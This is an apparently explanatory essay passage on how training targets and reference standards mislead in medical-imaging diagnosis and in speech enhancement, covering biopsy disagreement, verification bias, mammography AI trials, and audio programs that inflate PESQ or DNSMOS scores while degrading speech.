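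Better evidence would come from the diagnostic test that Knoll and colleagues suggested after the first fastMRI competition, applied to learned and conventional reconstructions of the same fast scan. The patient's later history could also serve as the reference standard. Researchers would count missed and invented lesions separately and ask readers how confident they were. The reply would be right if readers found more real lesions with the learned reconstruction without reporting more false ones. Some patients should have abnormalities absent from the training data, since the U-Net's failure on children's brains suggests that learned expectations are least reliable there.

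Few studies come close to this. In the review by Mai and colleagues, 9 of the 14 studies that stated an acceleration of eightfold or more, where the model has the most to fill in, reported no assessment by readers. Such a test also needs many patients. If 80 scans contained no invented lesions, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level.

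## Should a diagnostic model learn the doctor's reading or the patient's outcome?

Unlike a model that reconstructs scans, which learns from better scans, a diagnostic model learns from labels. These can come from one doctor's reading of the image, the consensus of a panel of doctors, a laboratory test on tissue or blood, or what later happens to the patient. For example, a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, might show a suspicious speck, and a biopsy might find an early cancer there, but the woman might have lived to 90 without ever noticing it. The reading, the biopsy and the outcome would all be correct, but a model trained on each kind of label would learn to predict something different.

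### Four sources of labels

Doctors' readings are the easiest labels to get. According to slides on the National Academies website, every hospital's image archive holds X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, while X-rays matched with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find. But a reading leaves out whatever the radiologist overlooked and whatever radiologists have never learned to look for, and people who are never scanned have no reading at all. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that a model trained on such labels can do no better than today's doctors, since it is marked wrong when it notices something they missed.

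A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). In one group of patients, *KneeFS-Net* (2026), a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, had an average agreement of 0.764 with individual radiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same answers scored 0.823 against the consensus of three radiologists. The radiologists agreed with each other at 0.869, so the model's 0.823 doesn't mean that it grades as well as they do. A panel can't correct an error that all its members share, and most images never get a panel because experts' time is expensive.

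Laboratory tests can detect things an image shows only indirectly, such as a virus or the shape of cells, but they can also be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that compared chest CT scans with a single PCR test for COVID-19. The scans were positive for three quarters of the patients whose PCR test was negative, and the study counted these results as errors. But PCR can miss the disease early on, so some of those scans may have been right. The people without a laboratory result to use as a label are mostly those no doctor thought worth testing.

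Outcomes are closest to what patients care about, and they can show that a whole panel was wrong, but someone has to decide how long to wait for them. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Shorter studies made MRI look worse at identifying people without the disease, presumably because some patients it had flagged hadn't developed it yet. Treatment also changes outcomes. If doctors give the sickest-looking patients a drug that works, those patients do well, and a model trained on survival may learn to predict better survival for patients who look sicker. Patients who move away or die of something else may have no usable label.

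### The judgment inside a biopsy

Doctors usually treat a biopsy as the definitive test after a suspicious breast scan, but a pathologist still has to classify the tissue under a microscope. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested how consistently pathologists do this. The study used one slide from each of 240 biopsies. Three internationally recognised experts classified every slide independently, then met to agree on a final diagnosis for each. Separately, 115 practising pathologists from eight US states classified 60 slides each, which gave 6,900 readings.

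The four categories were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Experts' own first readings that matched it | Participants' readings that matched it | Participants' readings that were more serious | Participants' readings that were less serious |
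|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 91% | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 80% | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 97% | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 97% | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, participants matched the panel on 75.3% of readings. Halasey reports in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* that pathologists resented the suggestion that nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. They had a point, because atypia made up 30% of the test slides but only 4 to 10% of biopsies in practice, and participants couldn't examine more tissue or ask for a second opinion. But the mix of slides doesn't explain the 48% match rate for atypia.

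It also isn't clear who was wrong. The three experts initially agreed on only 75% of the slides, and their match rates in the table are inflated because they set the final answers themselves. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' do. Pathologists don't always agree with themselves either. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read biopsies they had diagnosed six months before and gave the same answer for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia.

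Discussion sometimes did better than a majority vote would have. On one slide, two of the three experts missed a tiny spot of invasive cancer, but the panel confirmed the cancer when it met.

Outcomes can't easily settle disputes about atypia. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* gathered ten biopsies that local pathologists couldn't agree on. In every case, the tissue surgeons later removed was benign and the next yearly mammogram was normal. The first biopsies could still have contained atypia, because atypia only raises the risk of cancer. Following thousands of women could show whether a diagnosis of atypia predicts cancer, but not whether a pathologist had diagnosed it correctly in any one of them.

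Developers nevertheless use such labels as the right answers. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used three experts' consensus diagnoses of 240 digital slides. A program that scores well against those diagnoses has learned how those three experts separate one diagnosis from another.

### Who gets the test, and who sees the result

Even an accurate reference standard can mislead if it depends on the test researchers are checking. Researchers usually score a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

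Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. The scan flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Doctors then biopsy everyone whom the scan flagged, but only a tenth of the rest. Researchers who count only the people with a biopsy result get the middle column of this table:

| | Everyone, true diagnosis | Only the 253 people biopsied | Everyone, diagnosed by a doctor who saw the scan |
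|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 80 | 80 | 125 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer, flagged | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 810 | 81 | 820 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% | 93% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% | 95% |

The middle column shows verification bias. It leaves out 18 of the 20 cancers that the scan missed, so the scan looks far more sensitive than it is. It also leaves out most of the healthy people the scan correctly cleared, so the scan looks far less specific than it is. Researchers could follow up the other patients instead of taking tissue from them. But according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, using two standards creates a new bias if they disagree, which can go in either direction.

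The last column shows incorporation bias, which arises when the test is part of its own reference standard. Here nobody has a biopsy, and a doctor who has seen the scan makes the diagnosis. The doctor is right whenever the scan is right, and accepts its result half the time when it is wrong. So 10 missed cancers are recorded as healthy and 45 false alarms as cancer, which makes the scan look better on both measures. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives the example of checking whether a hand X-ray predicts surgery, when the surgeons looked at the same X-ray before they decided to operate.

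Both problems also affect training. If a model is trained only on biopsied patients, its data will include few of the cancers that doctors didn't suspect. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses may learn to repeat the errors of whatever test the doctors relied on.

### What patients' pain revealed about knee X-rays

People can report pain whether or not a doctor suspects anything. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look similar. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* describes how a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson looked for the reason. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that radiologists' usual measure leaves out. Researchers developed that measure, the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence grade, in the 1950s on white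 British patients.

Pierson's team used X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person had also answered a questionnaire that scores each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 people to predict this score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295. They also trained it to predict, as a secondary target, the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, to steer it towards medically relevant details.

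In the test group, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's prediction also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%).

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* says the model "eliminated" racial disparities in X-ray assessment. That goes too far, because the model left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained. It also wasn't very good at predicting any one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

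The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of target. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much on average.

Predicting pain from an image of the knee doesn't prove that the pain is in the knee, contrary to the reasoning in the National Academies slides on the study. Dartmouth Health describes how Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays from the same research project to train models that "predicted" whether people drank beer or ate refried beans, although neither habit is visible in a knee. The models had learned shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that help predict an answer but have no sensible connection to it.

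Pierson's team had tested for several shortcuts. The network's predictions still tracked pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and also after they adjusted for age, weight and recruitment site. When they trained the network on four of the five sites and tested it on the fifth, its predictions accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. People for whom the network predicted worse pain were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even compared with people who had started out in equal pain. These results make it likely that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grade omits, though nobody has worked out what those signs are.

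The grade may therefore describe bone damage correctly and still be a poor guide to pain. A patient's report shows whether the knee hurts but not why. Causes outside the knee could explain much of the remaining gap, such as the stress of living with racism, which UNC School of Medicine mentions in its account of the study. Kelli Allen, a researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told The Science Writer that X-rays will never match pain perfectly and that asking the patient is best.

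The choice of measure could affect who gets a new knee. The team simulated a rule under which doctors consider surgery for people with both severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't show whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain.

### Heart attacks that doctors didn't test for

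The knee study had a pain score for every patient. But in an emergency department, doctors decide who gets tested for a heart attack, so the patients they don't test have no result. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* presents Obermeyer's work on this problem with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. Up to 90% of the tests are wasted, yet missed heart attacks are still a leading cause of malpractice claims. Doctors could be testing many patients who don't need it while failing to test some who do.

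Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which patients would turn out to have a blocked artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk and left many high-risk patients untested. The doctors might have noticed something that wasn't in the records, so the researchers checked what happened to the patients. The low-risk patients gained little from testing, while the untested high-risk patients had serious heart problems and died at rates high enough to suggest that doctors should have tested them. A comparison of shifts on which staff happened to test more or fewer people supported the same conclusion.

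Even a heart attack is hard to define in a dataset. Physiologically, it is a blockage that kills heart muscle, but the records have no column for that. Obermeyer asks whether the model should predict troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, or a particular change in the heart's electrical trace. Patients get either test only if a doctor orders it, so the records may contain neither result for a patient whose heart attack nobody suspected.

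### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

Interval cancers, which appear after a clear breast screening and before the next one is due, are also an outcome that can reveal missed disease. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis.

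The Swedish MASAI trial judged an AI system by interval cancers. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, the AI system helped decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

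ecancer announced this as a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial doesn't establish that there was any reduction. Its aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so while saving radiologists a lot of work.

Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the numbers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. So the calculation is roughly:

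With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. The rest of the additional cancers might have appeared later or not at all.

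The European paper presents the extra detections as a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm could fit the same description. A better test would be whether later screening rounds find fewer cancers in the AI group, as they should if AI is finding the same cancers sooner. Studies that only count detections don't show whether this happens. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, from Germany, reported 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

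Interval cancers work better for judging a screening programme than for labelling individual images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 women who later developed interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of the cases and nothing abnormal in the other 69%. A model trained to flag all 119 would learn partly to find overlooked tumours and partly to guess who is at risk. An overlooked tumour calls for a biopsy, while a raised risk might call only for more frequent screening.

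### Cancers that would never have mattered

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Lost in digitization* explains that it differs from a false positive because the abnormality meets the pathological criteria for disease. A pathologist's correct diagnosis can therefore leave the patient worse off. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on study design.

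The range is wide partly because nobody can observe overdiagnosis in an individual. Doctors usually treat the cancers they find, so nobody learns what would have happened without treatment. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. Suppose they follow two similar groups of 10,000 women long enough for slow cancers to appear. Doctors diagnose 600 cancers in the group offered screening and 500 in the other. About 100 of the 600 were probably overdiagnosed, but all 600 women have biopsies showing cancer, and the records don't show which 100 were overdiagnosed.

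A model trained on those biopsies gets as much credit for finding a harmless cancer as for finding a deadly one. A more sensitive model could therefore score higher by finding more harmless cancers, which would lead more women to have surgery they don't need.

### When each source should prevail

A tissue diagnosis should usually take precedence over an image when the question is whether a disease is present now. Its reliability depends on the diagnostic category. Pathologists agree on invasive cancer well enough to use a single label, but for atypia it would be more honest to train on the range of their opinions. If only some patients had a biopsy, developers also need another way to find out whether the others had the disease.

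An expert's reading is the right target for a program that describes what an image shows, such as where a fracture is, and a panel is better than one expert where readers often disagree. Experts are also useful when a model was trained on something other than their readings, because they can check whether the feature it relies on makes medical sense. The patient's outcome should be the target instead when later events show that experts regularly miss something, as with the untested heart patients.

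We should use patients' outcomes to judge whether finding or treating a disease helps people, preferably in a randomised trial, since treatment otherwise distorts the comparison. The outcome also has to be one that matters, and it isn't enough that it really happened to patients, as was true of the costs that the hospital algorithm used as a proxy for need.

A patient's report of whether something hurts should take precedence over the X-ray, the grade and the model's prediction. A low predicted pain score is no reason to doubt someone who says their knee is sore.

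## In speech processing, when does the metric fail and when do the listeners?

Listeners decide how good a phone call sounds. But whether a cleaned-up call still contains the caller's words is a question of fact, and a whole panel of listeners can be wrong about it. Speech researchers have found clear cases of both the metric and the listeners failing. One program raised its score on a standard metric by producing audio that listeners rated below the untreated noisy audio. Another got the listeners' top rating while changing some of what people had said.

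### How listening tests work

The ITU's standard P.800 describes three kinds of listening test. In absolute category rating, the source of the mean opinion score, people hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In comparison category rating, they hear two clips and say how much better or worse one is than the other, from −3 to +3. In degradation category rating, they hear the original and the processed version and judge how much worse the processed one is. Researchers can't use this last test on real calls, which have no clean original.

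Another standard, P.808, adapts these tests for online workers. Sach and colleagues used it for the 2025 speech-cleaning competition and collected eight ratings per clip, the recommended minimum. Workers first rated practice clips that covered the full range of quality, so that they would use the scale similarly. The organisers also included clips of known very good or very bad quality to catch unreliable raters.

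Comparisons reveal small differences better than absolute ratings do, but the number of pairs grows quickly as programs are added. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings of six programs on 840 recordings. The absolute ratings required 5,040 clips and the comparisons required 12,600 pairs, typically with eight ratings each.

### PESQ, POLQA and DNSMOS

Because listening tests are slow and expensive, researchers often rely on metrics such as PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which the ITU standardised in 2001 for testing telephone systems. It compares the clean original with the version under test in five steps:

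1. It brings both recordings to the same loudness, so that a quiet copy doesn't lose marks for being quiet.
2. It lines them up in time, because a phone network can delay speech.
3. It converts each recording into an estimate of what the ear picks up, which is roughly how loud each pitch is at each moment.
4. It measures the differences between the two estimates, which engineers call disturbances.
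5. It combines the disturbances across pitch and time and converts the result into a predicted mean opinion score.

The ITU has since withdrawn PESQ in favour of POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), which also compares the two recordings using a model of hearing. PESQ is still the usual metric in research on speech cleaning.

Engineers also use a measure of fidelity that involves no model of hearing, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR). It splits the output into a louder or quieter copy of the clean recording and whatever is left over:

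SI-SDR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the copy / energy of the leftover)

Energy here is the sum of the squared samples. In the earlier phone-call example, the clean samples are 2, 5 and 3, and the output samples are 1, 5 and 5. The best-fitting copy is the clean recording multiplied by about 1.1, and its energy is 46.4. The leftover has an energy of 4.6, so the ratio is about 10 and the SI-SDR is about 10 decibels. Turning up the volume of the output wouldn't change the SI-SDR.

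DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings of the speech, the background and the overall quality of a recording without needing a clean original. Researchers can therefore use it on real calls, but it cannot check whether the words have changed. In *UniPASE*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several cleaning programs on noisy recordings with echo. One program raised the average DNSMOS score from 1.39 to 3.35, slightly above the 3.28 for the clean recordings, but a speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 10% to 42%.

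### A program trained on PESQ

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, examined what happens when developers train a program on the same metric they use to judge it. They trained one neural network design several times on the same noisy speech and changed only the loss. One version minimised the mean squared error of the waveform. Another, which they named the PESQetarian, maximised PESQ. Gradient descent can't work with the original PESQ formula, so they used a close approximation.

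| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ (PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's POLQA score was far below that of the noisy input, although its PESQ score of 3.82 would have placed it among the best programs available and both metrics predict the same kind of rating. The POLQA figures cover just over half of the recordings, because the others didn't meet that metric's requirements, such as containing at least three seconds of speech. The PESQetarian's SI-SDR was −19.8 decibels, which means that the part of its output that didn't match the clean speech had nearly 100 times the energy of the part that did.

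Ten audio experts then listened to ten recordings. For each one, they heard the clean original, the noisy version and the outputs of three networks, in random order and without labels, and rated each version from 0 to 100. They rated the PESQetarian worst, probably because it had added high-pitched noises. The network trained on plain squared error did best of the three and was the only one they preferred to the noisy input.

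The word error rate barely changed, so the PESQetarian had ruined the sound but left the words recognisable to a machine. Listeners liked T13 best of the entries in the 2025 competition, but its words were harder for a machine to recognise.

Developers who train on PESQ usually combine it with other losses, so the result doesn't mean that squared error is the best target in general. But the 2026 transcription test by de Oliveira and colleagues suggests that combining losses may not be enough. Of the five cleaning programs tested, people understood the most words (81.2%) from one trained on squared error. They understood 77.7% and 76.1% from two programs trained on mixed losses that included PESQ. The program that scored 77.7% had the highest POLQA score of the five.

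### One loud click

To look for more weaknesses in PESQ, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third network to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible. The network added a click at the start of each recording, so loud that nobody could hear the speech after it. The researchers had to cut the first half-second and filter out the lowest frequencies before using the recordings in the listening test.

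They then tried the click without a neural network, setting the first sample of each noisy recording to 666 and changing nothing else. This raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

The trick works because of how PESQ matches loudness in its first step. Suppose a one-second recording has 16,000 samples with a typical size of 0.1. Its energy is 16,000 × 0.1², or 160. The click adds 666², or about 444,000. If we ignore PESQ's initial filtering, the recording now has about 2,800 times as much energy as it should. PESQ compensates by dividing every sample by the square root of that figure, about 53. This shrinks the noise along with everything else, so the later steps measure far too little disturbance.

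PESQ also misses the click itself, because it analyses a recording in short windows that fade in from zero, and the click falls exactly where the first window is zero. The trick does not follow an ITU guide's recommendation to leave at least half a second of silence at both ends of a recording.

The researchers blocked the click by estimating loudness from the 85th percentile, which a single huge value can hardly change, instead of adding up all the squared samples. The modified metric still agreed closely with the original PESQ on ordinary recordings (correlation of 0.973).

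But the PESQetarian had never relied on the click, so the fix didn't affect its high-pitched noises. A further experiment showed that other weaknesses in PESQ were easy to find. The researchers directly adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings to raise PESQ, keeping the first and last few hundred samples fixed to rule out clicks. The adjustments could in principle have moved the recordings close to the clean originals, which score 4.64 according to de Oliveira and colleagues. Instead, the noise became louder, and PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73.

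### Predictors trained on listeners' ratings

Metrics trained on listeners' ratings have similar weaknesses. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) added a small signal to each recording produced by seven programs from the 2026 competition. They adjusted this signal to raise the average score from four predictors, including DNSMOS, with a penalty for changing the recording too much.

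All four scores rose for every program. For one leading entry, DNSMOS rose from 2.96 to 3.67, and NISQA, another predictor, rose from 3.11 to 5.10, although listeners' ratings only go up to 5. A fifth predictor, which the researchers hadn't optimised for, barely changed.

Eleven listeners then compared the original and adjusted versions side by side, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the adjusted versions between 0.2 and 1.2 points lower, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test was sensitive enough to detect a difference of 8.5 points between two of the competition's entries. The test used only ten recordings, but the results are precise enough to make an improvement of more than about 4 points unlikely.

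The same adjustments would have moved the competition's baseline program from 13th to 6th place on the public leaderboard. Only the top six entries went on to the listening test, so the baseline could have displaced a better program. Raising DNSMOS alone didn't help, because the other predictors' scores mostly fell. Ochiai and colleagues cite a team in another 2026 competition that used a similar method to raise its DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18. They recommend that organisers keep the predictors they use for ranking secret and base final decisions on listening tests.

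Predictors are weakest at choosing between good programs, where researchers most need them, even when nobody is trying to raise the scores. Huang and colleagues report that the best predictor of absolute ratings had a rank correlation of 0.779 with them, while the best figure for direct comparisons was only 0.487. Predictors picked the right winner more often when listeners heard a large difference.

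Metrics miss some improvements that listeners hear. The last stage of Rong and colleagues' program, UniPASE, adds high frequencies missing from its earlier output. On a scale from −3 to +3, 24 listeners preferred the result by 1.65 points. The DNSMOS score didn't change, because DNSMOS covers only frequencies up to 8 kilohertz, and the score from NISQA, which does cover the higher range, fell slightly. When the question is how something sounds, disagreements like these should count against the metric.

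### Fluent speech with the wrong words

T13 came from the URGENT challenges, a series of competitions for programs that repair many kinds of damaged speech. It was a generative program, meaning that it produced new speech resembling its training recordings, whereas predictive programs estimate the clean signal directly. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) describes hallucinations as "virtually non-existent" in predictive speech models but says they tend to occur in generative ones when the input is badly damaged or ambiguous. The invented part can sound as natural as the rest, just as a false lesion can look realistic in a scan.

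The competition's organisers check for this with Levenshtein phone similarity. A program transcribes the clean recording and the output into phones, the individual sounds of speech. It then counts the fewest substitutions, deletions and insertions that would turn one list into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of edits / number of phones in the clean recording

"Meet me at nine" has ten phones. If the output is "Meet me at five", the two n sounds in "nine" have become f and v, so the similarity is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If the output only drops the t from "meet", the similarity is 0.9. The measure depends only on the share of phones that changed, so it doesn't capture how much the change matters to someone trying to arrive on time.

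Averaged over four languages, T13's phone similarity was 0.58, the lowest of the thirteen programs that Sach and colleagues list. The highest was 0.73. Yet its mean opinion score over the same languages was the second-highest. The table below combines these results with the character accuracies that Saijo and colleagues measured with a speech recogniser:

| | T13's rating (rank of 13) | Phone similarity, noisy input | Phone similarity, T13 | Characters right, noisy input | Characters right, T13 |
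|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.69 (1st) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| German | 3.23 (3rd) | 0.47 | 0.61 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Chinese | 3.33 (2nd) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 69.3% | 20.1% |
| Japanese | 3.11 (4th) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 74.5% | 36.8% |

The recogniser did only slightly worse on T13's English output than on the noisy input, so the English result is less alarming than it first appears. The Chinese result is much harder to dismiss, since the recogniser got only a fifth of the characters right.

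Sach and colleagues listened informally to T13's English and German output and confirmed that it hallucinated a lot. Saijo and colleagues found that T13, whose training data contained no Japanese, sometimes made very noisy Japanese recordings resemble English or another European language. T13 also changed people's voices. It scored lowest for speaker similarity among the 22 entries in the ranking, one of which was the untreated noisy input.

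### Did the listeners get it wrong?

The listeners arguably did exactly what the organisers asked, which was to answer "How do you rate the overall quality of the following speech sample?" They were given neither the original nor a transcript, so they could not know when a natural-sounding sentence contained the wrong words. Saijo and colleagues themselves say that it would be difficult to penalise wrong words or a changed voice in such a test.

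This objection is right about errors like "five" for "nine", which listeners couldn't have noticed however carefully they listened. If people say that T13 sounds best, then it does sound best to them, even though some of its words are wrong. But their rating isn't evidence that the program preserved what the speaker said.

It works less well for gibberish. A fluent speaker should notice when speech contains no real words, and most people would count that against its overall quality. Sach and colleagues had reason to expect this, because earlier research had found that quality and intelligibility ratings usually rise and fall together. They call it surprising that listeners may simply have ignored intelligibility.

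The listeners' language skills could partly explain T13's high rating. The organisers asked for workers who were fluent in the language but couldn't easily verify that they were native speakers. In the first round, only 41.1% of the Chinese ratings passed the reliability checks. The published results don't show how much of the high rating came from the wording of the question and how much from listeners who couldn't follow the speech.

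Listeners don't always rate programs highly when they damage the words. In *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Zhang, Saijo and colleagues (2025) describe two entries that scored very well on DNSMOS and NISQA. A recogniser got 41% and 32% of the words right from their English output, compared with 62% from the noisy input. Listeners ranked them 18th and 15th of 23 in a test of the same type. The listeners may have noticed the missing words, or the audio may have had other faults that DNSMOS and NISQA didn't detect.

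Listening tests can also contradict each other on sound alone. The two 2026 entries that Ochiai and colleagues found to be 8.5 points apart had finished first and last of the six finalists in the competition's own listening test, but Ochiai's listeners preferred the one that had finished last. Those listeners worked in speech processing, heard different recordings and had the clean original for comparison, and it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

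### Checking the words as well

Sach and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of intelligibility or phone similarity alongside the mean opinion score. They also strongly recommend native listeners for generative programs and suggest studying direct comparisons. Native listeners would help identify gibberish, but they can't detect a plausible substitution any better than other fluent speakers. Comparing two cleaned versions might reveal that one has "nine" and the other "five", but checking which is right requires the original recording or a transcript.

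Phone similarity does use the original, but noise lowers the score even when the words haven't changed. In the transcription test by de Oliveira and colleagues, the untreated noisy speech had the lowest phone similarity, 0.59, although people understood it better than any cleaned version. The five cleaned versions scored between 0.70 and 0.83, and their ranking was nearly the same as the ranking based on people's transcriptions. Phone similarity is therefore useful for comparing cleaning programs but can be misleading about whether to clean a recording at all.

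A modern speech recogniser may be a better check. One called Parakeet ranked the clean, noisy and cleaned versions in the same order as people did. It also got 95% of the words right in the noisy recordings, while people got 86%. Its scores can therefore show which program does less damage, but they may make speech seem clearer than people will find it. Recognisers can also output words that nobody said. One recogniser sometimes produced the same text over and over, and the researchers had to limit how much these failures counted.

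In the 2025 competition, Saijo and colleagues ranked the programs on 14 measures, averaged the ranks within five groups and then averaged the groups. T13's average ranks were 1 for predicted quality, 21.7 for closeness to the clean recording, 17.5 for phones and similar measures, 21.5 for the speaker's voice and recognised characters, and 1 for listeners' ratings. The overall average was 12.5, which put T13 in 13th place. Averaging stopped T13 from winning, but it still lets pleasant sound compensate for lost words, which a minimum standard for the words would prevent.

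*ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* describes a contest in which the organisers used metrics to choose six finalists and listeners to rank them. The metrics included phone similarity, character accuracy and speaker similarity, so the organisers could screen out some programs that changed the words or the voice before listeners rated the sound. Most of the leading entries combined a generative part, which can restore missing sound, with a predictive part that stays closer to the recording.

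UniPASE, part of one of these entries, is trained in a way meant to prevent hallucinations. It starts from WavLM, a speech model trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings. Rong and colleagues gave one copy of WavLM clean speech and trained another to produce the same internal description from a damaged version. Other networks then turn that description into audio. The first stage's training target is therefore the description of the clean speech, rather than listeners' approval or the exact waveform.

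On test recordings from the 2025 competition, UniPASE had a character error rate of 12.9%, compared with 20.3% for a development version of T13 and 18.7% for the noisy input. Its phone similarity was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for T13. The best predictive program had a slightly lower character error rate, 11.1%, but UniPASE had higher predicted quality.

Rong and colleagues also trained a simplified version of UniPASE with and without WavLM's earlier training. Without it, the character error rate rose from 12.8% to 34.6%, while DNSMOS fell only from 3.35 to 3.29. The clean recordings scored 2.94 on DNSMOS. A developer who looked only at DNSMOS would have thought the two versions were about equally good and both better than the clean recordings.

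*AuraSE* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes word errors directly in the training reward. Its program generates several versions of each recording and learns to prefer those with higher scores. Predicted quality counts for 40% of the score, while word errors, similarity to the speaker's voice and similarity of meaning count for 20% each. The trained program ranked first on 11 of 12 metrics in tests on artificial mixtures of speech and noise, but those tests included the same kinds of measures as the reward. Better evidence is that listeners also rated it highest when they judged its output with reference to the noisy input.

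*StuPASE* (2026) used two separate listening tests. In one, 419 native English speakers judged sound quality. In the other, 349 listeners judged how closely the voice matched the clean original. The second test would expose a program that gives the caller someone else's voice, but a transcript is still needed to check the words.

Long gaps in a recording remain a problem even for programs designed to avoid hallucinations. Rong and colleagues tested one such program, UniPASE, on speech with gaps of roughly one to three seconds. The repaired recordings scored 4.13 on a metric that predicts listeners' ratings, close to the 4.22 for clean speech, but their word error rate was still 28%. On an emergency line, an audible gap could be safer than a fluent guess, because the operator would know to ask the caller to repeat what they said.

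## What does a language model learn when approval is the target?

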